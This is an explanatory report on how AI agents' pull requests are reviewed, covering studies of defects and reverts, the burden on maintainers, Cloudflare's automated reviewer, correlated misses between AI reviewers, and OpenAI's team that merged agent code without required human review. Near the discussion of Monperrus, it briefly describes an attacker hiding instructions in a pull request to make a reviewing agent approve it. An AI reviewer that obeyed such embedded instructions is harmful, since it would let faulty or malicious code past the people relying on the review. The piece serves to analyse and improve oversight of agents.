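One study searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests for patterns that often indicate a security flaw, such as a password written directly into the code. It found at least one such pattern in 2.9% of agent pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. The search was automatic and covered three programming languages. It can't confirm that a pattern is dangerous, and it misses flaws that depend on how the rest of the program works, which are also the hardest for a reviewer to see.

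To measure follow-up work, he counted later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most. Relative to the size of the original change, none of the five agents' pull requests needed measurably more of these commits than people's did. Codex's pull requests were reverted about half as often as people's, and Devin's somewhat more often than people's. The other three agents' revert rates were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate.

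The size of a change can distort both comparisons. Claude Code had suspicious patterns in 9.5% of its pull requests, about twice the human rate, but its typical pull request was more than nine times as long. A longer change is more likely to contain such a pattern, whoever wrote it. Per line of code, Claude Code's rate was only negligibly higher than the human rate.

Dividing follow-up commits by length creates the opposite problem, because it lowers the rate for long pull requests. Two later commits amount to 4 per 100 lines after a 50-line change, but only 0.4 after a 500-line one. Claude Code had the lowest rate of follow-up commits per line of any group, which may be largely because its pull requests were long.

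Selection is harder to correct for, because people decide which tasks to give an agent, which results to submit and which pull requests to merge. If a team gives its agent simple repairs and keeps difficult redesigns for its engineers, the agent's code should need fewer corrections even if the agent is the weaker programmer. Strict reviewers also make an agent's merged code look better, because they reject its worst work. Kraishan's results therefore reflect both the agents and the people who used them and reviewed their code.

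The revert figures have two further weaknesses. First, Kraishan identified reverts from the messages of later commits to the same file, so some of them may have undone a different change. Second, the human pull requests come from 810 repositories that also had agent work, but those repositories contain only 9,750 of the agent pull requests. The revert comparison includes 17,756 pull requests by Codex alone, so at least 8,000 Codex pull requests must come from other projects. Codex's low revert rate could partly reflect quieter projects, where people revert changes less often, whoever wrote them.

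*Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) reached a less favourable result. The study examined about 110,000 pull requests from June to August 2025, tracking how much of the code survived and how much people later changed, and found more change in agents' code than in human code. Its data include projects with few or no stars, where most agent work takes place, while Kraishan's projects all had more than 100 stars.

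Both results may be right for the projects they cover. A new program with few users often changes quickly regardless of who wrote it, and later changes can be improvements as well as fixes. But popular projects are more likely to have experienced maintainers who reject poor work, so Kraishan's reassuring result may not apply to a small project where the only person who reads the code is the one who asked for it.

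### Maintainers who didn't ask for the work

So far, the person reading an agent's pull request has often been the one who requested it. A maintainer of a public project may also receive agent pull requests from strangers. Requesting a change can take far less time than reviewing it, in companies as well as public projects. A company pays its employees for both tasks, while a volunteer maintainer can spend a free evening reviewing a change she never wanted.

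In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 78% of the 239 respondents said more pull requests had needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. Low-effort AI pull requests from newcomers were at least a minor issue for 61% and a major problem for 26%. These figures reflect respondents' impressions, and not all respondents were volunteers. The increase also includes pull requests from colleagues as well as strangers.

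Most respondents screened AI pull requests before reviewing them in detail. Two-thirds wanted the tests to pass first, 57% wanted a clear description, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Vague descriptions led 65% to postpone or skip a review. Only 19% used the same entry criteria for everyone. When a newcomer's pull request looked suspicious, respondents generally preferred to set conditions rather than close it automatically.

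Newcomers may learn less from code review as a result. Of the 195 people who explained how their communication had changed, 28% described becoming blunter or teaching less when they review AI-written changes. One respondent had stopped writing "long educational comments" on what looked like unedited AI output. That is reasonable if no one will learn from the comments, but the reviewer has to guess whether anyone will. A beginner who used an agent and understood the result could get the same short checklist as someone who never read it.

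Some evidence suggests that outsiders already find it harder to get changes accepted. In a study of 294 repositories cited in the survey, Afroz and colleagues found that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than they estimated it would have been without AI. That estimate depends on their assumptions about what would have happened without AI. The lower rate could mean that contributions got worse, that maintainers got stricter, or both.

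### The rules that projects and GitHub adopted

Most popular projects have no written policy on AI-assisted contributions, and those that do usually allow them. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of those policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

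Rules about disclosing AI use and taking responsibility for code depend on honesty, since a contributor can claim to have read code she hasn't. They still give a maintainer a reason to close a pull request without arguing about its quality. That saves time only if the maintainer can quickly recognise undisclosed AI work, or if the contributor can't answer a simple question about it.

In 2026 GitHub gave maintainers controls that don't depend on recognising AI. It added new settings for pull request access on 13 February and a limit on open pull requests from users without write access on 17 June (*Knowledge-Based Pull Requests*, 2026). Maintainers can exempt contributors they trust from the limit (*What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, 2026).

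The limit should work well against one person who uses an agent to submit thirty changes to a project in a day, but it won't stop thirty people from submitting one each. It applies equally to a careful newcomer who wrote two changes by hand. It doesn't apply to anyone with write access, so a maintainer can still merge any number of her own agent's changes without anyone else reading them.

Closing a project to outsiders would save the most time, but it would also shut out casual contributors. Older research by Pinto and colleagues, which the survey also cites, found that they made up 49% of contributors to popular GitHub projects and wrote less than 2% of the commits. Losing them would hardly reduce the amount of code, but some regular contributors and future maintainers presumably start as casual contributors.

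Of the 44 documents in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* that took a position, 12 supported restricting who may submit a pull request, and seven of those were policies that projects had adopted. Another 11 supported replacing pull requests. Zed, which makes a code editor, still accepts pull requests from the public. Its founder said that GitHub's social side will take longer to replace, and that "we're not going to strand contributors to prove a point".

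Two of the documents suggest that outsiders submit "prompt requests", which contain instructions for an agent instead of finished code. A maintainer could read a few sentences about delivery dates, decide whether she wants the change, and then have her own agent write it. She would not have to read code for changes she would never accept. For changes she does want, she would have to pay for the agent's run, and she would become the requester who reviews her own agent's work.

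## Automated reviewers and merging without a human reader

A team can use an automated reviewer to help its human reviewers, or it can accept the automated reviewer's approval instead of a human's. Accepting automated approval saves much more human time, but the team then relies on one AI system to find another's mistakes. The team needs to know how many faults the reviewer catches, and whether it tends to miss the same ones as the agent that wrote the code.

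### How Cloudflare's system reviews a change

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, first gave a model the diff and a rough prompt to find bugs. The model made many vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that didn't exist, and advised adding error handling to functions that already had it. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the replacement, in which several specialised reviewers report to a coordinator.

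The system runs as one of the project's automatic checks whenever an engineer opens a pull request or pushes new commits to it. It leaves out files that rarely need reading, such as lists of exact dependency versions, then decides how many reviewers to start based on the size and location of the change. The last two columns of the table come from the system's first month.

| Tier | Change | Reviewers | Reviews | Average cost |
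|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 10 lines | Coordinator and one general reviewer | 24,529 | $0.20 |
| Lite | Up to 100 lines | Coordinator and three reviewers | 27,558 | $0.67 |
| Full | Anything larger, or any change to security-sensitive files | Coordinator and up to seven specialists | 78,611 | $1.68 |

The seven specialists cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, Cloudflare's engineering rules, and whether the project's instructions for AI agents are still accurate. Each one can search the rest of the codebase and labels each finding as a critical issue, a warning or a suggestion.

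Their prompts also list what to ignore. The security reviewer should report a password written into the code, for example, but not a risk that depends on unlikely conditions. Cloudflare found these exclusions more valuable than the rest of the prompt, because developers quickly learn to ignore a tool that raises many speculative warnings.

The coordinator usually runs on a more capable and expensive model than the specialists. It merges duplicate findings, drops those it classifies as speculative or wrong, and reads the source code to check uncertain findings. This makes the comments more reliable, but the coordinator can also drop a real fault. If the specialists found 70% of the serious faults and the coordinator wrongly dismissed a tenth of those, only 63% of the serious faults would be reported to the engineer.

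The coordinator then approves the pull request if the review produced only suggestions, or a few warnings that pose no risk to live systems. If several warnings suggest a pattern of risk, it withdraws any earlier approval. A single critical finding blocks the merge. A human reviewer can force an approval by writing "break glass" in a comment.

Developers also have a milder way to dismiss a finding, which is to reply to it. If a developer replies "won't fix", the system treats the finding as resolved. If the developer disagrees and gives reasons, the coordinator either accepts them or responds with a counterargument. A developer who requested a change from an agent therefore has considerable influence over the automated check of that change.

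### What Cloudflare's own figures show

Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 pull requests. The median review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds, and the average one cost $1.19. Engineers used "break glass" 288 times, or on 0.6% of pull requests.

The reviewers produced 159,103 findings, about 1.2 per review. The number of distinct problems was presumably smaller, because the average pull request went through 2.7 reviews and the system repeats any finding that the developer hasn't fixed. Cloudflare writes that the security reviewer had the highest share of findings rated critical, at 4%, but in the company's table the code quality reviewer's share is 8.6%. The code quality reviewer also produced 6,460 of the roughly 7,400 critical findings in the table.

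Cloudflare says the system flags real bugs with "impressive accuracy" but gives no accuracy figure. The low number of overrides is weak evidence of accuracy, because the rules lean towards approval, which needs no override, and developers can dismiss findings without one.

The company doesn't consider the system a replacement for human review. It says AI reviewers struggle to judge whether a change moves the software's design in the right direction, and to find bugs that depend on the timing of events. They can detect that a change alters how other systems connect to the software, but can't confirm that the owners of those systems have adapted.

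### How often developers act on the comments

Outside researchers have measured reviewers like these mainly by what developers do with their comments. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, collected 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code from 300 active open-source projects, covering 2022 to November 2025. AI reviewers started 56% of the conversations.

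Some comments included replacement code that the developer could apply directly. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted if a later commit made the line closer to the suggestion than to the original and the change remained in the merged code. The rows for numbers adopted are calculated from their adoption rates.

| | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Code suggestions | 25,673 | 88,011 |
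| Share adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Number adopted | about 14,500 | about 14,600 |
| Suggestions about defects | 616 | 33,019 |
| Share adopted | 53.7% | 16.7% |
| Number adopted | about 330 | about 5,500 |

Developers therefore adopted as many suggestions from AI reviewers as from people, but they considered about six AI suggestions for each one they used, compared with fewer than two from people. The AI reviewers' lead on defects is probably exaggerated, because the table counts only comments that contain replacement code, and people often describe a bug in words and leave the fix to the author.

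The adoption rate is also lower than the reviewers' precision, the share of their comments that identify a real problem. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that somebody had answered but not adopted. In 24% of them, the developer had fixed the problem another way, so the comment had been useful. Another 29% were incorrect, and 16% were unnecessary. These shares may not hold for the many suggestions that nobody answered.

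In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) analysed how developers responded to 31,073 comments from CodeRabbit, the most widely installed code-review app on GitHub's marketplace, in 239 public projects up to September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments and rejected 56.3%, while the rest started a discussion. Of the comments about how the code functions, they rejected 35.8% as invalid, a category that includes false alarms, repetition and remarks outside the scope of the change. For comments about maintainability, the most common objection was that the advice didn't fit the project's practices.

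Developers had replied to only 9% of CodeRabbit's comments on code in these projects. Someone who agrees with a comment may simply fix the code, and someone who finds it useless may ignore it, so the replies could make the comments look worse or better than they are. The acceptance rate rose over the period, and today's reviewers run on better models. Lin and colleagues also trained small models to predict which comments developers would reject. The best had an F1 score of 76%, which combines the share of its predicted rejections that were correct with the share of rejected comments it found. A filter like this could spare developers many bad comments, but it would also hide some good ones.

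Neither study can show what share of the real defects the reviewers found, because nobody had a complete list of defects. On benchmarks with known defects, the best results range from about a third to 80%. Agarwal and colleagues quote a practitioner who claims that CodeRabbit catches about 82% of planted bugs, with a false-positive rate of 15%. These figures depend so much on which bugs the testers chose that a team can't safely apply any of them to its own code.

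### When two reviewers miss the same faults

A team that distrusts one automated reviewer can add a second, and how much this helps depends on whether the two miss different faults. Suppose each misses 30% of faulty changes. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If they miss exactly the same changes, 30% still get through and the second reviewer adds nothing. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is

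m² + r × m(1 − m)

where m is the share each one misses and r is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

| Correlation between misses | Faulty changes both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.21 | 13% | 55% |
| 0.78 | 25% | 15% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

The two middle values come from studies of language models doing other work. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten models as judges of other systems' output and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. As a result, the ten judges provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for equally correlated measurements gives the same answer:

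n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

As n grows, the result approaches 1/r, or about 4.8. Even a hundred judges like these would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between their errors ran from 0.74 to 0.82, and the value of 0.78 is the middle of that range. These correlations probably overstate how much the models share mistakes, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Two perfect forecasters who both gave the event a 10% chance would have identical errors without sharing any flaw.

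A third study, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), found that even a different kind of system may not help much. It compared language models with decision models, a cheaper type of judge, on grading work against criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. The errors remained correlated with each vendor's more capable models. The study couldn't separate shared training from other possible causes of the correlation, such as criteria that left important conventions unstated.

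None of these studies tested code review, where the correlation could be higher or lower. It is a particular concern when the same model writes and reviews the code. An agent usually tests its code and corrects the mistakes it finds, so the remaining faults are the ones it missed. If a reviewer built on the same model misses 30% of ordinary bugs, it may miss far more of these. However, the reviewer starts without the writer's half-finished reasoning, and this could help it notice a bad assumption.

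Only 928 of the conversations Zhong and colleagues collected began with an agent reviewing agent-written code. In 94% of those, the agent was reviewing its own work.

Using another vendor's model to review code helps only if the reviewer has the information it needs. If nobody wrote down that an online shop's delivery date should follow the customer's time zone, models from two companies can make the same mistake when working from the same issue. A different kind of check may be more useful than another model. For instance, someone who knows the correct date would see the error after placing a test order with a Sydney address.

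Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. A software team could do the same by giving both reviewers fifty of its own past bugs and counting how many both miss. Reviewers that miss different bugs may also raise different false alarms, so the test should include some sound changes too. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound changes, independently of the other, and either objection blocks a merge, the two together would block 19% of them.

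### The reasons practitioners give

Agarwal and colleagues collected arguments for and against automated review from public writing by software practitioners. They gathered 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, used language models to label the arguments in a sample of 3,100, and worked out by hand how the arguments relate. The study doesn't measure how common each view is among practitioners. Vendors wrote some of the documents, and AI may have written others.

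Supporters of automated review point to feedback within minutes and more changes reviewed in a day. They also say it finds real defects, especially those involving several files, and handles routine problems so that people can concentrate on design. Critics reply that it misses faults that depend on timing and raises false alarms in very confident language, such as a "critical" database vulnerability in a safe query. They also worry that an approving comment makes people less careful. Agarwal and colleagues treat the overall effect on quality and security as contested.

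Some practitioners fear that if people stop reading changes closely, nobody will understand the code well enough to help when the automated reviewer passes a hard case to a person. This objection would apply even to a very accurate reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues haven't tested whether people lose this understanding.

### The argument for ending human review

Monperrus (2026) takes the strongest position in *The End of Code Review*, arguing that human review is no longer a necessary part of checking software. His most persuasive argument is against the usual compromise, in which an agent writes the code and a person must approve it. An agent can produce hundreds of lines of plausible code with errors that are hard to see in a diff. The reviewer sees tidy code and passing tests, doesn't have time to check thoroughly, and approves the change. The company then has a queue of waiting changes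 and a false sense of security. Monperrus would have an independent agent review the code, with people involved only if that agent is uncertain or the change crosses a set risk threshold.

Silent approvals grew at the company with the productivity target, which makes this description plausible. But the weakness of human review doesn't show that automated review works well. Monperrus presents no new data, and much of his evidence is agents' scores on SWE-bench. METR's maintainers rejected many changes that had passed that benchmark's tests.

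He also argues that agents can serve the other purposes of review at lower cost, by enforcing style and explaining changes to anyone who asks. He acknowledges that teams would lose some informal conversation and suggests pair programming and mentoring instead. These would take up some of the time saved by ending review.

Monperrus accepts that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family may have the same blind spots. To reduce missed defects, he would require several independent agents to agree before a merge, and for security he would add specialised reviewers. This could work well, but the calculation above shows that it depends heavily on the agents being independent. He also concedes that an attacker could hide instructions in a pull request to make the reviewing agent approve it. Cloudflare removes text that imitates the markers separating parts of its prompt, which blocks one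 form of this attack, but an attacker can also write an instruction in plain words.

His proposal is less radical than its title suggests, because it keeps human review for major design decisions, security-critical code in regulated systems, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. The last exception could cover many changes. In the shop example, the agent isn't told that the owner has a preference about time zones, so it has no reason to request human review. The agents that Trinh and colleagues tested missed most gaps of this kind.

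### Sorting changes by risk

Many practitioners would rather have people read risky changes closely and let routine ones pass after automated review, because reviewers have limited attention. In the invented team described earlier, agents open 30 pull requests a day, of which about 14 contain a serious error. With four hours available, the reviewers can spend eight minutes on each pull request and catch 30% of the faulty ones, or about four. They can instead spend 20 minutes on each of 12 pull requests and catch 60% of the faulty ones among those 12.

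If they choose the 12 at random, they will pick five or six faulty changes and catch about three, which is worse than skimming everything. If the sorting puts ten faulty changes among the 12, they catch six. Sorting catches more than skimming when the 12 include more than half of all the faulty changes. They can also sort so that the changes nobody reads are easy to undo, an advantage this count leaves out.

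It is hard to predict a change's risk before anyone has read it. Cloudflare's rules are based on the number of lines and files changed and where the files are. The delivery-date repair might alter eight lines in a file whose name has nothing to do with security, and so get the lightest review, even though a mistake would show every Australian customer the wrong date. This weakness is tolerable for Cloudflare because the tiers only determine how much automated review a change gets. It would be more serious if the same rules determined whether a person reviewed the change at all. A developer in a hurry could also learn the threshold and split her change to stay below it.

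A better rule would depend on who a mistake would affect and how quickly the team could reverse it. Someone has to judge this for each part of the codebase and keep the judgement up to date, which takes some of the attention that sorting is supposed to save. Agarwal and colleagues conclude from practitioners' accounts that requiring human approval for everything slows changes down, while requiring it only for important changes lets most of the work through quickly. Some practitioners want a person to write the riskiest code as well as review it.

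### Keeping a named person responsible

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI agents help at every stage of a pull request, including choosing the reviewer, while people keep the important decisions for the sake of judgement, accountability and the team's understanding of its own software. A simple way to apply this is to require a named person to answer for every merge.

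The best argument for such a rule is that it changes what people do before review begins. A developer who knows she will have to deal with angry customers if the delivery date is wrong has good reason to specify the time zone and read the result. She may also start fewer agents, because she can't leave all the reading to a colleague. One practitioner quoted by Agarwal and colleagues says that review improves when a team bans "the AI did it" as an excuse.

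Requiring a named person to answer for each merge doesn't ensure that the person reads the code. An engineer whose manager expects 30 merges a day will probably sign them unread, and the company will have someone to blame but no additional check. The rule therefore needs a limit on how many changes one person can answer for, which brings back the delay that automated review was meant to remove.

Monperrus answers the accountability argument differently. He thinks questions such as whether a feature invades users' privacy should be settled in the requirements and in monitoring after release, not in line-by-line review. This is reasonable for choices that somebody anticipated, but an agent can also make choices that nobody thought about, and the diff may be a person's first chance to notice them.

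Combining a person with an automated reviewer does not guarantee better results either. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which AI assistance led human reviewers to report more minor problems but no additional serious ones. The AI's comments may have drawn their attention to the easier faults.

### OpenAI's team without required reviews

The most detailed account of merging agent code without a required human reader is *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), which describes how a team at OpenAI built an internal software product in which Codex wrote every line. The team had three engineers at first and later seven. They began with an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later it contained about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. People could review these pull requests but didn't have to, and agents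 often merged their own.

A rough calculation shows why the team stopped requiring review. A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each. Cisco's reviewers began to find fewer defects when they read more than 400 to 500 lines an hour. At that pace, reading 3.5 pull requests a day would take each engineer about five hours. In an interview summarised by Tessl, a company that makes tools for reviewing agents' code, Lopopolo traced the team's trust in the code's quality to when a third engineer joined and there were more pull requests than the team could review. The team seems to have relied on the agents first because it had to, and then built the checks to make that workable.

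Codex reviews its own changes, requests reviews from other agents, and keeps revising until they all approve. It can start a separate copy of the application for each change, use it through a web browser, read its logs, and record a video of a bug before and after the fix. Running the application gives Codex evidence of how the software behaves, so its mistakes in reading code matter less.

The team also limits what agents can build. Automatic rules divide the code into layers and determine which layers may depend on which. The team keeps design documents and plans in the repository, because the agents can't use a decision that exists only in a chat thread or an engineer's memory. People choose the work, turn users' complaints into criteria the software must meet, and check the results. The agents are supposed to consult them when a task needs human judgement.

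Without people reading every change, poor patterns spread because Codex copied whatever it found in the repository. For a time, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They then wrote their preferences as rules and set up recurring agent tasks to find violations and propose repairs. People can review most of these repairs in under a minute, and the system merges them automatically. Some of the review work moved first to a weekly clean-up after the merge, and then to writing rules.

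Lopopolo estimates that the team built the product in about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. Hundreds of people at OpenAI have used it, some every day, so it evidently works well enough to be useful. He writes that the product "breaks, and gets fixed", but he gives no rate of defects, reverts or security problems, and he doesn't compare the project with a similar one that required human review. The team doesn't yet know whether the design will stay coherent over several years.

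The conditions were also unusually favourable. The team started with no old code, could arrange the whole repository to suit Codex, and worked at the company that makes it. The users were mostly colleagues, with some outside testers, so a broken feature probably did less harm than it would in a hospital or bank. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can read, mistakes take little effort to fix and waiting holds up a lot of work. That holds for an internal tool, but not for a system where a mistake could delete customers' records. He warns against assuming that other teams could get the same result without a similar investment.

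A commentary on Martin Fowler's software engineering website, also titled *Harness Engineering*, draws a more cautious lesson from the project. It recommends using such checks to direct human input to where it matters most, not necessarily to eliminate it. Other teams at OpenAI may not have gone much further than that. Staff said at a company event that Codex reviews every internal pull request, but those teams may still require a human review as well.

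He and colleagues provide some of the outcome data missing from OpenAI's account. At the company they studied, the share of changes that were reverted didn't rise as the company began to approve some changes automatically. This is moderately reassuring, since the company has paying customers and years of older code. But the revert figures combine changes that people read with changes that nobody read, so the average could hide a higher failure rate among the unread ones.
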